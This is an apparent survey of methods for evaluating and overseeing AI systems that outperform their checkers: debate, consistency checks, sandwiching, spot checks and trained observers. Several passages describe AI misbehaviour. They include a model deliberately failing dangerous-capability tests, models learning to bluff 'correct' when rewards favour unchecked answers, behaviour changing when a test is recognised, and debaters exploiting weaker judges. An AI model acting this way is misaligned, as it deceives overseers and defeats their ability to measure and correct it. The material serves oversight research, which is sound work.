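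The graders allowed only minor corrections, as journals often do. Whether a flaw is minor is a matter of judgement, especially when the grader hasn't repaired it. Some proofs were borderline, so the best system passed six or seven problems and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed four or five, a gap of between one and three problems.

Most contributors had supplied their own proof, but this helps a grader less than an answer key would, because a solver may take a different route that the grader has to check from the beginning. One system used a strategy that a problem's contributors had considered and found too tedious to pursue. Graders may therefore have to read long arguments that people would have avoided writing.

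Wrong proofs can also become more convincing before an expert sees them. Howlett describes how developers have other models check a proof and point out problems, then have the solver try again. This improves the results, but it also selects for mistakes that the checking models can't detect. As with HARDEN's edited questions, the more attempts a system makes, the more likely a faulty one is to pass the check. An expert who knows that a proof passed such a check also needs to know how many attempts came before it.

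### Help from critiques and debate

An expert's job is easier if a model can point to a specific fault. Bastounis and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to do this for the Navier–Stokes proof, which is far too long to compare with its code line by line. They named a part of the paper and asked the model to find discrepancies between it and the code. In each of their two published examples, the model took a little over three minutes to return formulas from both versions and locations in the code. They then checked the discrepancies by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. They had told the model that they suspected a mistranslation, so its agreement alone would have been weak evidence. The formulas and locations are much better evidence because anyone with the right training can check them.

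A critique is less useful if the judge can't check it. In the 25-question trial on UQ, reviewers also rated the validator's written reasoning. For three of the models, the reviewers and the validator had rejected every answer, and the reviewers considered the reasoning accurate for at least 96% of them. The figure was 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model with any accepted answers. The sample is small, but it suggests that the validator's explanations were least reliable for the answers that were hardest to judge.

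In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks a winner. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. The debaters could give the judge information it lacked by quoting relevant passages. When the judge had the same information but was less capable, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. Grading a hard proof is closer to the second case, since the judge has every line and still can't tell whether the argument works.

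Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight weakens as the gap in ability between a system and its overseer grows. They had models of different strengths play games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to prevent it, and fitted curves to the results. For a system rated 400 Elo points above its overseer, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game and 10.0% of the time when the overseer had to find a weakness deliberately hidden in code. These estimates are rough because they come from simplified games and a fitted model. The two rates may differ partly because the overseer in the debate game argues for an answer it already knows to be correct, while in the code game it has to find the fault itself.

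## Finding errors without an answer key

An evaluator who can't tell whether an answer is right can sometimes still prove that the solver has made a mistake. If two answers can't both be true, at least one is wrong, even when nobody knows which. Suppose a forecaster gives event A a 60% chance, event B a 50% chance and the two together a 5% chance. Out of 100 equally likely futures, A happens in 60 and B in 50. That makes 110, so at least 10 futures must contain both. In general,

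P(A and B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1.

The evaluator knows that the three forecasts conflict before either event is due. Raising the third forecast to 10% or lowering the first to 55% would remove the conflict. The errors in the three forecasts must therefore add up to at least 5 percentage points, but the numbers don't show which forecast to change.

### Turning one question into many

Programs can already write forecasting questions from the news, and each question can produce several checks. The table starts from the question "Will the central bank lower its main interest rate before 1 March?"

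| Change | New question | What the forecasts must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Will the bank not lower its main rate before 1 March? | The two chances add up to 100% |
| Rewording | Will a cut in the bank's main rate come before 1 March? | The chances are equal |
| Later deadline | Will the bank lower its main rate before 1 June? | The new chance is at least as high |
| Second event | Will the bank lower its main rate and unemployment pass 6%, both before 1 March? | The new chance is no higher than that of either event alone |
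| Condition | If the bank lowers its main rate before 1 March, will unemployment pass 6% by then? | This chance times the original one equals the chance of both |

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes every consistency check as a pair of relations. If the questions are related in one way, the true answers must be related in another. People have to verify the two relations, but not the answers.

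A check can be flawed, just as a test question can. One of the paper's example pairs asks whether a banana variety's share of exports will fall below 50% "by 2035" in one question and "before 2035" in the other. Some readers would count the year 2035 in the first question but not in the second. A small gap between the two forecasts therefore wouldn't prove an error, though a large one would still be hard to justify.

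### Chess engines

Chess engines play far better than people, so nobody can reliably check whether an engine has rated a single position correctly. But the rules of chess make some positions equivalent. If a position has no pawns and castling is no longer possible, for example, rotating the board does not change the position's value. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), and looked for equivalent positions with different ratings.

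| Change to the position | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap White and Black | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

The small differences are ordinary imprecision, but the large ones, which appear in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%), are real mistakes. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because White could force checkmate.

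Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced failures by a factor of only three to seven. At one search setting, the ratings differed by more than 0.5 in 0.05% of random positions, compared with 0.2% to 0.5% when a program repeatedly altered positions to make the ratings diverge. An evaluator who samples at random could therefore easily miss a strong system's worst mistakes.

### Forecasts and legal decisions

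Fluri and colleagues wrote or collected 380 forecasting questions and turned them into 1,220 variants. They ran each variant several times and took the median answer. The table shows how often the answers broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall, such as sporting records | 42.0% | 16.0% |
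| Bayes' rule, which links the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The paper takes the last row as a sign that more complex checks may keep exposing errors as models improve. However, the scale for Bayes' rule uses a square root, so a gap of 0.04 between the two sides of the equation counts as 0.2. GPT-4's poor result in that row may be partly due to this stricter threshold.

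Chance can also make answers differ. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates variation between repeated runs of one prompt from variation between prompts that differ only in irrelevant details. Fluri and colleagues measured variation between repeated runs by asking exactly the same question four times, and found that it explained less than a fifth of the large violations in the rewording check.

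The models in the table are old, and newer ones largely pass some simple checks. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), eight of nine models always gave the same answer to reworded versions of a question, while people did so about 85% of the time. Consistency still varies on other material. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), repeated answers about worldviews conflicted 5% of the time for Claude Opus 5 and 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

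In law, an evaluator can find errors by comparing a model's decisions on related cases, without knowing the right decision in any of them. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 real suspects and asked whether to grant bail. They then changed each record in ten ways, for example by adding earlier crimes or turning a misdemeanour into a felony. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Few judges would dispute that a worse record should never help a suspect, though this is a principle of justice rather than a law of logic.

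They also tested a smaller model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact in the case rarely changed the prediction. But when they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped, compared with 7% of its "violation" predictions. Finding that fact requires access to the model's internal calculations, which outside evaluators of commercial systems usually don't have.

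### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Evaluators can check a forecaster's consistency without waiting for events, so they would like to use it as an early estimate of accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), using ten rules of probability. GPT-4o turned existing forecasting questions into sets of related ones, and another model call rejected sets that lacked the intended relation.

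They measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee. With the forecasts of 60%, 50% and 5% from the start of this section, the bettor sells $1 bets on A and B for 60 and 50 cents and buys a $1 bet on both happening for 5 cents, which leaves $1.05 in hand. If exactly one event happens, the bettor pays out $1. If both happen, the bettor pays $2 and collects $1. If neither happens, the bettor pays nothing, so the profit is always at least 5 cents.

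The actual measure uses prices that move with each bet, so it penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. For example, forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite add up to 110%, while forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 90%. Both pairs are off by 10 points, but the second scores more than five times as badly.

Paleka and colleagues compared these scores with the same forecasters' Brier scores. In the table, a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

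| Check | Questions from prediction sites | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Both events | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Either event | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second measure of inconsistency, which allows for sampling noise, gave higher combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. So consistency tracked accuracy, but which checks worked depended partly on the questions. Better models also tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Errors on a general knowledge exam correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the combined results in the table. An evaluator who picks the best check after seeing the outcomes will overrate it. Evaluators also can't use a correlation across forecasters to tell which of one forecaster's answers are wrong.

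### Asking a model to grade its own answers

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses a four-step procedure to check a model's answers against the model's own later judgement of them.

1. The model answers a question from an existing test, and the procedure continues only if the answer is right.
2. The model writes five new questions about the same concept.
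3. It answers each new question, and also writes a slightly wrong answer to it.
4. In a separate conversation, the same model grades these answers.

If the grade isn't the expected one, the model has made a mistake somewhere. In one example, a version of Claude asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It answered "third cousins", then rejected that answer when grading it. The answer was correct, because grandchildren of brothers are second cousins and the children of second cousins are third cousins. The mistake was in the grading, so an evaluator who replaced the rejected answer would have introduced an error.

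The average reported rate is 0.62, on a scale that doubles the share of unexpected grades so that random grading scores 1. The models therefore gave unexpected grades about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call their result a lower bound because the procedure misses every wrong answer that the model marks correct. The bound covers mistakes in either answering or grading, so the share of wrong answers could be lower. The rate also depends heavily on the task. In a simpler version, a model wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept and later classified it as one or the other. GPT-o3-mini scored 0.03 on that version and 0.66 on the full procedure.

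UQ's validators use a similar check, in which they infer the question from an answer. A model that makes the same mistake both times will pass either check.

### Four versions of an easy question

Asking a question in several versions is useful even when an answer key exists. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with 544 elementary prompts in families of four. In one prompt, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. Google created the test and also makes some of the 18 models tested.

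The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single prompts correctly. Given four tries at a family, they always succeeded at least once, but they succeeded on all four tries for only 80.5% to 92.4% of families, with an average of 85.8%. Much of this drop comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try gets all four right 89% of the time. The models' failures were spread across many families, so a correct answer to one version did not guarantee a correct answer to the next. If the failures had all fallen in a few families that the models couldn't solve at all, the family score would have stayed near 97%.

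These results exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five leading models had failed in four attempts. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that the leading models improved significantly over six months. Google is running a public competition until 15 December to collect everyday questions that models still get wrong.

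### Bounds from imperfect human labels

Conflicting answers also reveal human errors. Suppose two people label the same 100 items and disagree on 19. At least one of them is wrong on each of the 19, so together they make at least 19 errors, and their average accuracy is at most 90.5%.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, use such bounds to test whether a model labels items more accurately than the average person. They assume that one person's being right never makes another less likely to be right. Two people who are each right with probability p then agree at least p² of the time, so

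p ≤ √(observed agreement).

For agreement of 81%, this gives a bound of 90%, barely lower than the bound without the assumption. Shared mistakes make people agree more often, which raises the bound but doesn't make it false.

The paper uses the model's agreement with the combined human labels as a lower bound on the model's accuracy. This requires a second assumption, that when the human label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right label as to repeat the wrong one. The model's errors don't have to be fully independent of the human errors, but they must not follow them too closely.

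A model trained on labels from similar people could break this assumption. Suppose the human labels are right on 90 of 100 items. The model matches 85 of those, repeats 8 of the 10 wrong labels and gets the other 2 right. It is correct on only 87 items, yet it agrees with the human labels on 93, so the method would put its accuracy at 93% or more. This is the same problem as shared errors among judges, with people as one of the judges.

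Xu, Walder and Xu applied the method to 10,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by whether one sentence implies or contradicts the other. The formula gives an upper limit of 87.9% on the labellers' average accuracy, based on how often they agreed with each other. The model SemBERT agreed with the combined labels 91.9% of the time, so the researchers certified it as better than the average labeller with 99.99% confidence. But the formula assumes that all labellers are equally accurate. Without that assumption, the paper's upper limit rises to 90.4%. SemBERT's score is still higher, but the same calculation then gives only about 70% confidence. Both confidence figures account for the limited sample, but not for the possibility that the assumptions about shared errors are wrong. Those assumptions held in two small experiments with known answers, in which people identified the most common colour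 or shape in a picture. The researchers recommend collecting a few true labels to check the assumptions for any new task.

### Consistent answers can still be wrong

Correct answers are always consistent, but consistent answers can still be wrong. A chess engine that rated every position a draw would pass all four of the chess checks. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can pass several of their checks by answering 50% to everything. By their formulas, it would pass seven of the ten. The three it would fail had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions under the betting measure, and two of them use conditional chances. More informative forecasts can also be consistent but wrong. A forecaster that mistakenly believes the central bank has already announced a cut will give a high chance to a cut and a low chance to no cut, and the two will add up to 100%.

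Correcting an inconsistency doesn't necessarily correct the error behind it. Suppose the true chances of A and B are 60% and 50%, and the chance of both is 40%. Raising the forecast for both from 5% to 10% makes it consistent with the other two forecasts but leaves it 30 points too low. Paleka and colleagues built a program that adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts in much this way. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but they did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other checks.

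Instructions to be consistent had a similar effect in the earlier study, where Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write the opposite of each question and answer both together. Large negation errors fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, while large rewording errors rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The rise is about five questions out of 104, so it could be chance, but there is no sign that the improvement on negated questions extended to reworded ones.

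These experiments changed only prompts and outputs. Training the model could have a larger effect, because a developer can reward it for passing the checks whether or not its answers are true. An evaluator can keep some types of check out of training, and Paleka and colleagues suggest having another model search for checks that the forecaster is likely to fail. Such checks would expose a forecaster that had learned only the familiar patterns. The evaluator still needs outside evidence, such as the outcomes of some events or a sample of verified answers, to find errors that are consistent with one another.

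## What an overseer can conclude from the results

Suppose a system answers 48 of 100 hard questions correctly. If the questions were new to it and the marking was sound, it can do at least some work at that level. The 52 failures are harder to interpret. Twenty of the questions might be broken, and the system might be able to solve 60 of the other 80 but have solved only 48 because of the evaluator's prompts and time limits. A system that can solve 48% of sound questions and one that can solve 75% could therefore get the same score.

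### Measuring capability

A high score can mislead too. The answers may have leaked, or the marking may accept incomplete work, as some SWE-bench Pro tests did. But an evaluator can look for those faults by writing new questions and rechecking the accepted answers. No comparable check can establish that a low score reflects the limit of a system's ability, because a better prompt, a bigger budget or another attempt might have worked, as further attempts did for GPT-6 Astra on the Erdős conjectures.

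A system's score also depends on how the evaluator elicits its answers. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested one of Anthropic's models on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. It scored 57.2% when asked directly, 61.9% when the prompt began with five solved examples, and 65.6% when it also reasoned through each question 20 times and a scoring model picked the best attempt. Bowman and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as a few examples or some extra training, makes it perform well. By that definition, an evaluator has to try such interventions before claiming that a system can't do something. Extra training requires many sound questions with known answers, so generated questions are useful for it even when they make a poor test.

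A system might also fail on purpose. If it recognises a test of dangerous abilities and has learned that good results lead to restrictions, it could give wrong answers, and repeating the test wouldn't help. No system can fake a valid proof of something it is unable to prove, so failures are weaker evidence than successes. This is a problem for safety because developers often need to show that a model can't do something. An overseer who reports a failure should say which prompts, budgets and training the evaluators tried.

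### Testing a method of supervision

If nobody can judge a system's answers, researchers can't tell whether an oversight method led the overseer to the right verdict. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The non-experts use an oversight method to try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts judge how well they did only at the end. The non-experts are then in the same position as someone supervising a superhuman system, but the experimenter can still count the mistakes.

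In their trial, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with answer keys and used the simplest possible method, letting people chat with the model. They used MMLU and QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. Readers had only five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages.

| Who answers | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
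| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Published estimate for experts or untimed readers | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The result is encouraging, but it comes from only four people per task. The researchers left out one more participant from each group, who did better alone than the model. They also revealed the right answer after every question, which nobody can do for a real overseer. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. On the 84 MMLU questions where the group's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

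Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model on an MMLU question were less likely to get it right. They suspect that people often answered for themselves when they knew the subject and otherwise accepted what the model told them. That strategy helps only while people know things the model doesn't. In their own experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model was right on 75% of the questions when asked directly, and people who consulted it were right on 71%, so they would have done better by accepting every answer. An oversight method therefore has to beat both unaided people and people who always accept the model's answer, and a study that leaves out the second comparison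 can make a useless method look good.

Rein and colleagues built GPQA in 2023 with this kind of experiment in mind. A specialist in biology, physics or chemistry wrote each question. A second specialist in the field tried it and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and a third specialist tried the new version. Three people with advanced training in other fields then tried it with free use of the web, typically for more than half an hour. The specialists got 65% right and the outsiders 34%, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-4 scored 39% at best, between the two groups. Leading models now score above 90% on the most carefully validated part of the set, and the specialists no longer outscore them.

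Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found most existing benchmarks either saturated or unreliably labelled, so they used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Hidden tests or a hidden solution, rather than an expert, determine whether an answer is correct. A critic helped the weaker judge in three of five pairings, mainly by getting it to approve fewer wrong answers. They say it is still a hypothesis that this would happen in fields where no program can check the answer. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses a human expert, but only to judge the final document that a non-expert has produced with a model's help.

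Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 items about ten little-known developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each item pairs a true statement with a false one. People chose correctly 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Those percentages match 38 and 53 people out of 92, and in a group that small, 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance. The debate improved on people's earlier beliefs but hardly made them reliable judges. GPT-5.2, serving as the judge, was right 84.9% of the time before any debate. The set is therefore a reasonable test of human overseers but a weak one for model overseers, which already answer most items correctly.

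### When no expert stands above the system

Sandwiching requires someone who can tell which answers were right. Once a system outperforms every expert, the experimenter can no longer be more capable than the system, so they have to be better informed. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task like this, in which models guess a blogger's gender from the blog's text. Models are far better at this than people, but the researchers still know the right answers because the bloggers' gender is on record.

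Building a question from a hidden solution also gives the experimenter an answer that the system has to find, but many such questions are too easy to check. For example, anyone can check a proposed factorization by multiplying the factors, without help from a debate or a critic. Testing a supervision method requires questions that are hard both to solve and to check without knowing the hidden solution.

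An experimenter who plants a fault knows where it is and can check whether the overseer finds it. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) uses small Python programs with one deliberate change, such as n − 2 in place of n − 1. The overseer has to work out whether the program is faulty and where, with whatever help the method provides. However, a strong system's own mistakes may look nothing like the planted ones. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) offers long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, in which experts have confirmed the reasoning or marked specific errors. It covers more subjects, but it depends on experts to check the solutions.

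So hidden solutions can replace the expert in parts of mathematics and programming, but not for questions of judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming. Oversight methods often break a difficult task into easier pieces, but some will still be judgements like this one, on which experts disagree. According to the paper, dividing the task still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole. Even then, the experimenter has no correct answer to compare with the overseer's.

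### Spot checks

An overseer of a system in daily use can draw some of its answers at random and check them thoroughly. If the system's error rate is e, the chance that n randomly chosen answers are all correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If the error rate is 1%, the probability that 300 answers contain no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. An overseer who checks 300 answers and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, when no errors are found, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers checked, which is about 10% for 30 answers and 0.1% for 3,000. A single error among 300 answers raises the limit to about 1.6%. If the reviewers notice only half of all errors, finding none in 300 answers supports a limit of about 2%.

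An error rate below 1% may still be too high, since it allows up to 10,000 errors in a million answers. The average can also hide a weak spot. Suppose 5% of the questions are of a type that the system gets wrong one time in ten. If it makes no other errors, its overall error rate is 0.5%, and 300 random checks have about a 22% chance of finding no errors. An overseer who suspects a weak spot should sample those questions separately.

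More seriously, the overseer can sample only the answers that someone can check. If those answers make up 60% of the work, 300 checks that find no errors provide no evidence about the other 40%, and the overall error rate could be as high as about 40%. This is a problem of what Burden calls external validity, the extent to which a study's conclusions hold outside its original setting.

Partial knowledge can let people check more of a system's answers. A heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from such verdicts, which rule out one option without identifying the right one. Suppose each question has four options and experts rule out one of the three wrong ones at random. A wrong answer will then match the excluded option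 a third of the time, so the system's error rate is three times its match rate. If 5% of its answers match, about 15% are wrong. These verdicts are easier to get than full ones but less informative. If 300 of them produce no match, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3%, compared with 1% for 300 full verdicts that find no errors. The estimate fails if experts tend to exclude obviously wrong options, which a good system would avoid anyway.

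### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

Overseers have mostly indirect evidence about whether a system that behaves well where they can check also behaves well where they can't, and that evidence is not very encouraging.

Kordi and colleagues divided each of their datasets into ten difficulty bands, trained models on one band and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring bands and less on more distant ones. Sometimes it left a model worse on a distant band than it had been before. The models were small and every question had a known answer, so these results can only suggest what would happen with questions that people can't answer.

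Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, studied ways of getting a model to reveal which statements it represents as true. One method trains a probe, a simple formula that reads a true-or-false signal from the model's internal activity. The probe learns from easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, and the researchers then apply it to harder material. Other methods use no answer key and look for a set of labels that fit together. All of these methods had done well on ordinary test data, so the researchers added complications that real work is likely to contain:

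- a feature more conspicuous than truth, such as a character in the prompt who agrees with one of the solutions
- training examples that are nearly all of one kind, such as safe computer commands with few or no malicious ones
- questions with no factual answer, such as political value judgements, mixed in with mathematics

No method worked reliably on any of them. On statements from a fact-checking site, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. An overseer who had tested the probe only on numbers would have had no warning of this.

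Training can also teach a system to behave differently where nobody can check. Bottman and Oblomkov trained small models to say whether a program is correct. A model can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, and another program can confirm that. It can also answer "correct", which no test can fully confirm. Suppose the reward is b for any answer of "correct" and r for a bug report that works, and the model's reports work with probability p. Faced with a faulty program, the model earns b by bluffing and pr on average by looking for the bug. Honesty should therefore survive when

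pr / b > 1.

One of the coding models began with a p of 0.735, so equal rewards would favour the bluff, and r has to be at least 1.36 times b. In the experiments, which also covered logic problems and school mathematics, no run above this threshold ended with honesty collapsed. Below it, honesty usually collapsed unless the model improved quickly enough at supplying answers that the checker accepts. Too large a reward for bug reports caused the opposite fault, and both coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy when pr was three times b.

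A model that has learned to bluff calls nearly every faulty program correct. An overseer who checks only its bug reports would miss this, because its false statements are all claims that a program is correct, which no test confirms. In one of the logic tasks, a probe trained beforehand could still read the truth from a collapsed model's internal activity, so the model had not lost the information when it answered wrongly. The researchers deliberately rewarded the unchecked answer, and a developer could avoid doing so where both answers can be proved. For most code, though, a reward that accepts programs when the available tests find nothing wrong also rewards unchecked answers.

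### Whether the system can tell that it is being tested

Mixing test questions into a system's ordinary work helps only if the system can't pick them out. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which leading models, when asked, sorted transcripts into tests and real use well above chance. The exact rates are less certain, because *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that 11.25% of the variance in such measurements came from which model had produced the examples of real use, enough to change how models rank. A prompt that brings out the ability in one model can leave another near chance, so a low recognition score, like any other low score, may understate what the model can do.

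Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested made it act covertly more often, and adding such reasoning made it do so less often. Searching a model's written reasoning for mentions of a test isn't enough to rule out this effect. The *Model Organism* paper cites evidence that knowledge about evaluations may make a model behave more safely even when it never mentions them.

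Generated questions are probably easier to recognise than real ones. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes recognition caused by the task itself from recognition caused by an unrealistic environment. If users often set the same odd task, a system will suspect a test in real use too, and its test results will still be representative. But few users ask for the factors of a 600-digit number during a customer complaint, so results from such a question may not be representative. Developers can build more realistic tests by removing identifying details from real conversations and having a new model continue them. According to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), models suspect a test in these simulations about as often as in real traffic. That comparison involves whole conversations, so it doesn't show how much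 a hidden solution alone raises suspicion.

The drawback of realistic material is that nobody knows the right answer to most of what users ask. An overseer could compromise by planting a fault in real work, such as a bug in code that a customer has submitted for review. The overseer then knows what the system should find, and the rest of the work is genuine.

### Overseers trained on generated questions

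People can't read everything that a widely used system produces, so developers would like to train models to oversee it. Questions about a model's own behaviour suit this training because developers can get the answers by running the model, without needing anyone more capable than the model to write them.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) applies this idea to Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers gave the model a second role, an observer that answers questions about what the ordinary assistant has done or will do. In one kind of training question, the observer sees a user's message and predicts some feature of the assistant's reply, and the researchers check the prediction against five actual replies. In another, the assistant receives a secret instruction, such as to speak like a pirate, and the observer has to work out the trait from the reply. In a further stage, the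 observer predicts how the assistant's behaviour would change if the message were edited.

They then tested the observer on behaviour it had not been trained on, including flattery, lying, cheating on programming tasks and falsely claiming to have run code. The table gives the chance that each method rates a bad example as more suspicious than a good one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Average score |
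|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained to be more honest in general | 0.864 |
| More capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Model trained to interpret the assistant's internal activity | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant itself | 0.776 |

Two larger models trained on the same questions scored only 0.684 and 0.647, so the observer seems to benefit from sharing the assistant's internal workings. Training the observer also made the assistant easier, on average, for the other methods to monitor.

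When misconduct is rare, an observer that scores 0.907 can still be wrong about most of the transcripts it flags. An observer with this score could catch 80% of bad transcripts and flag 15% of good ones. If one transcript in 1,000 were bad, only about one flag in 190 would be right. The test of cheating on programming tasks also used only 40 examples.

The main objection is that the tests covered only misconduct that researchers could label. Nobody has a reliable set of examples of cheating subtle enough to fool an expert, so nobody can yet say how well the observer would detect it. Like the systems it oversees, the observer has to carry its success on checkable questions over to uncheckable ones. And because the observer shares weights with the assistant, it might pick up the habit of concealment from an assistant that had learned to hide something. None of the tests involved an assistant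 trained to evade the observer.

If developers use an overseer's verdicts as a training reward, the system may learn to satisfy the overseer without behaving better. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker model as the judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Using the overseer only for audits reduces this risk, but developers then lose a training signal they badly want. Practical experience is also lacking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.
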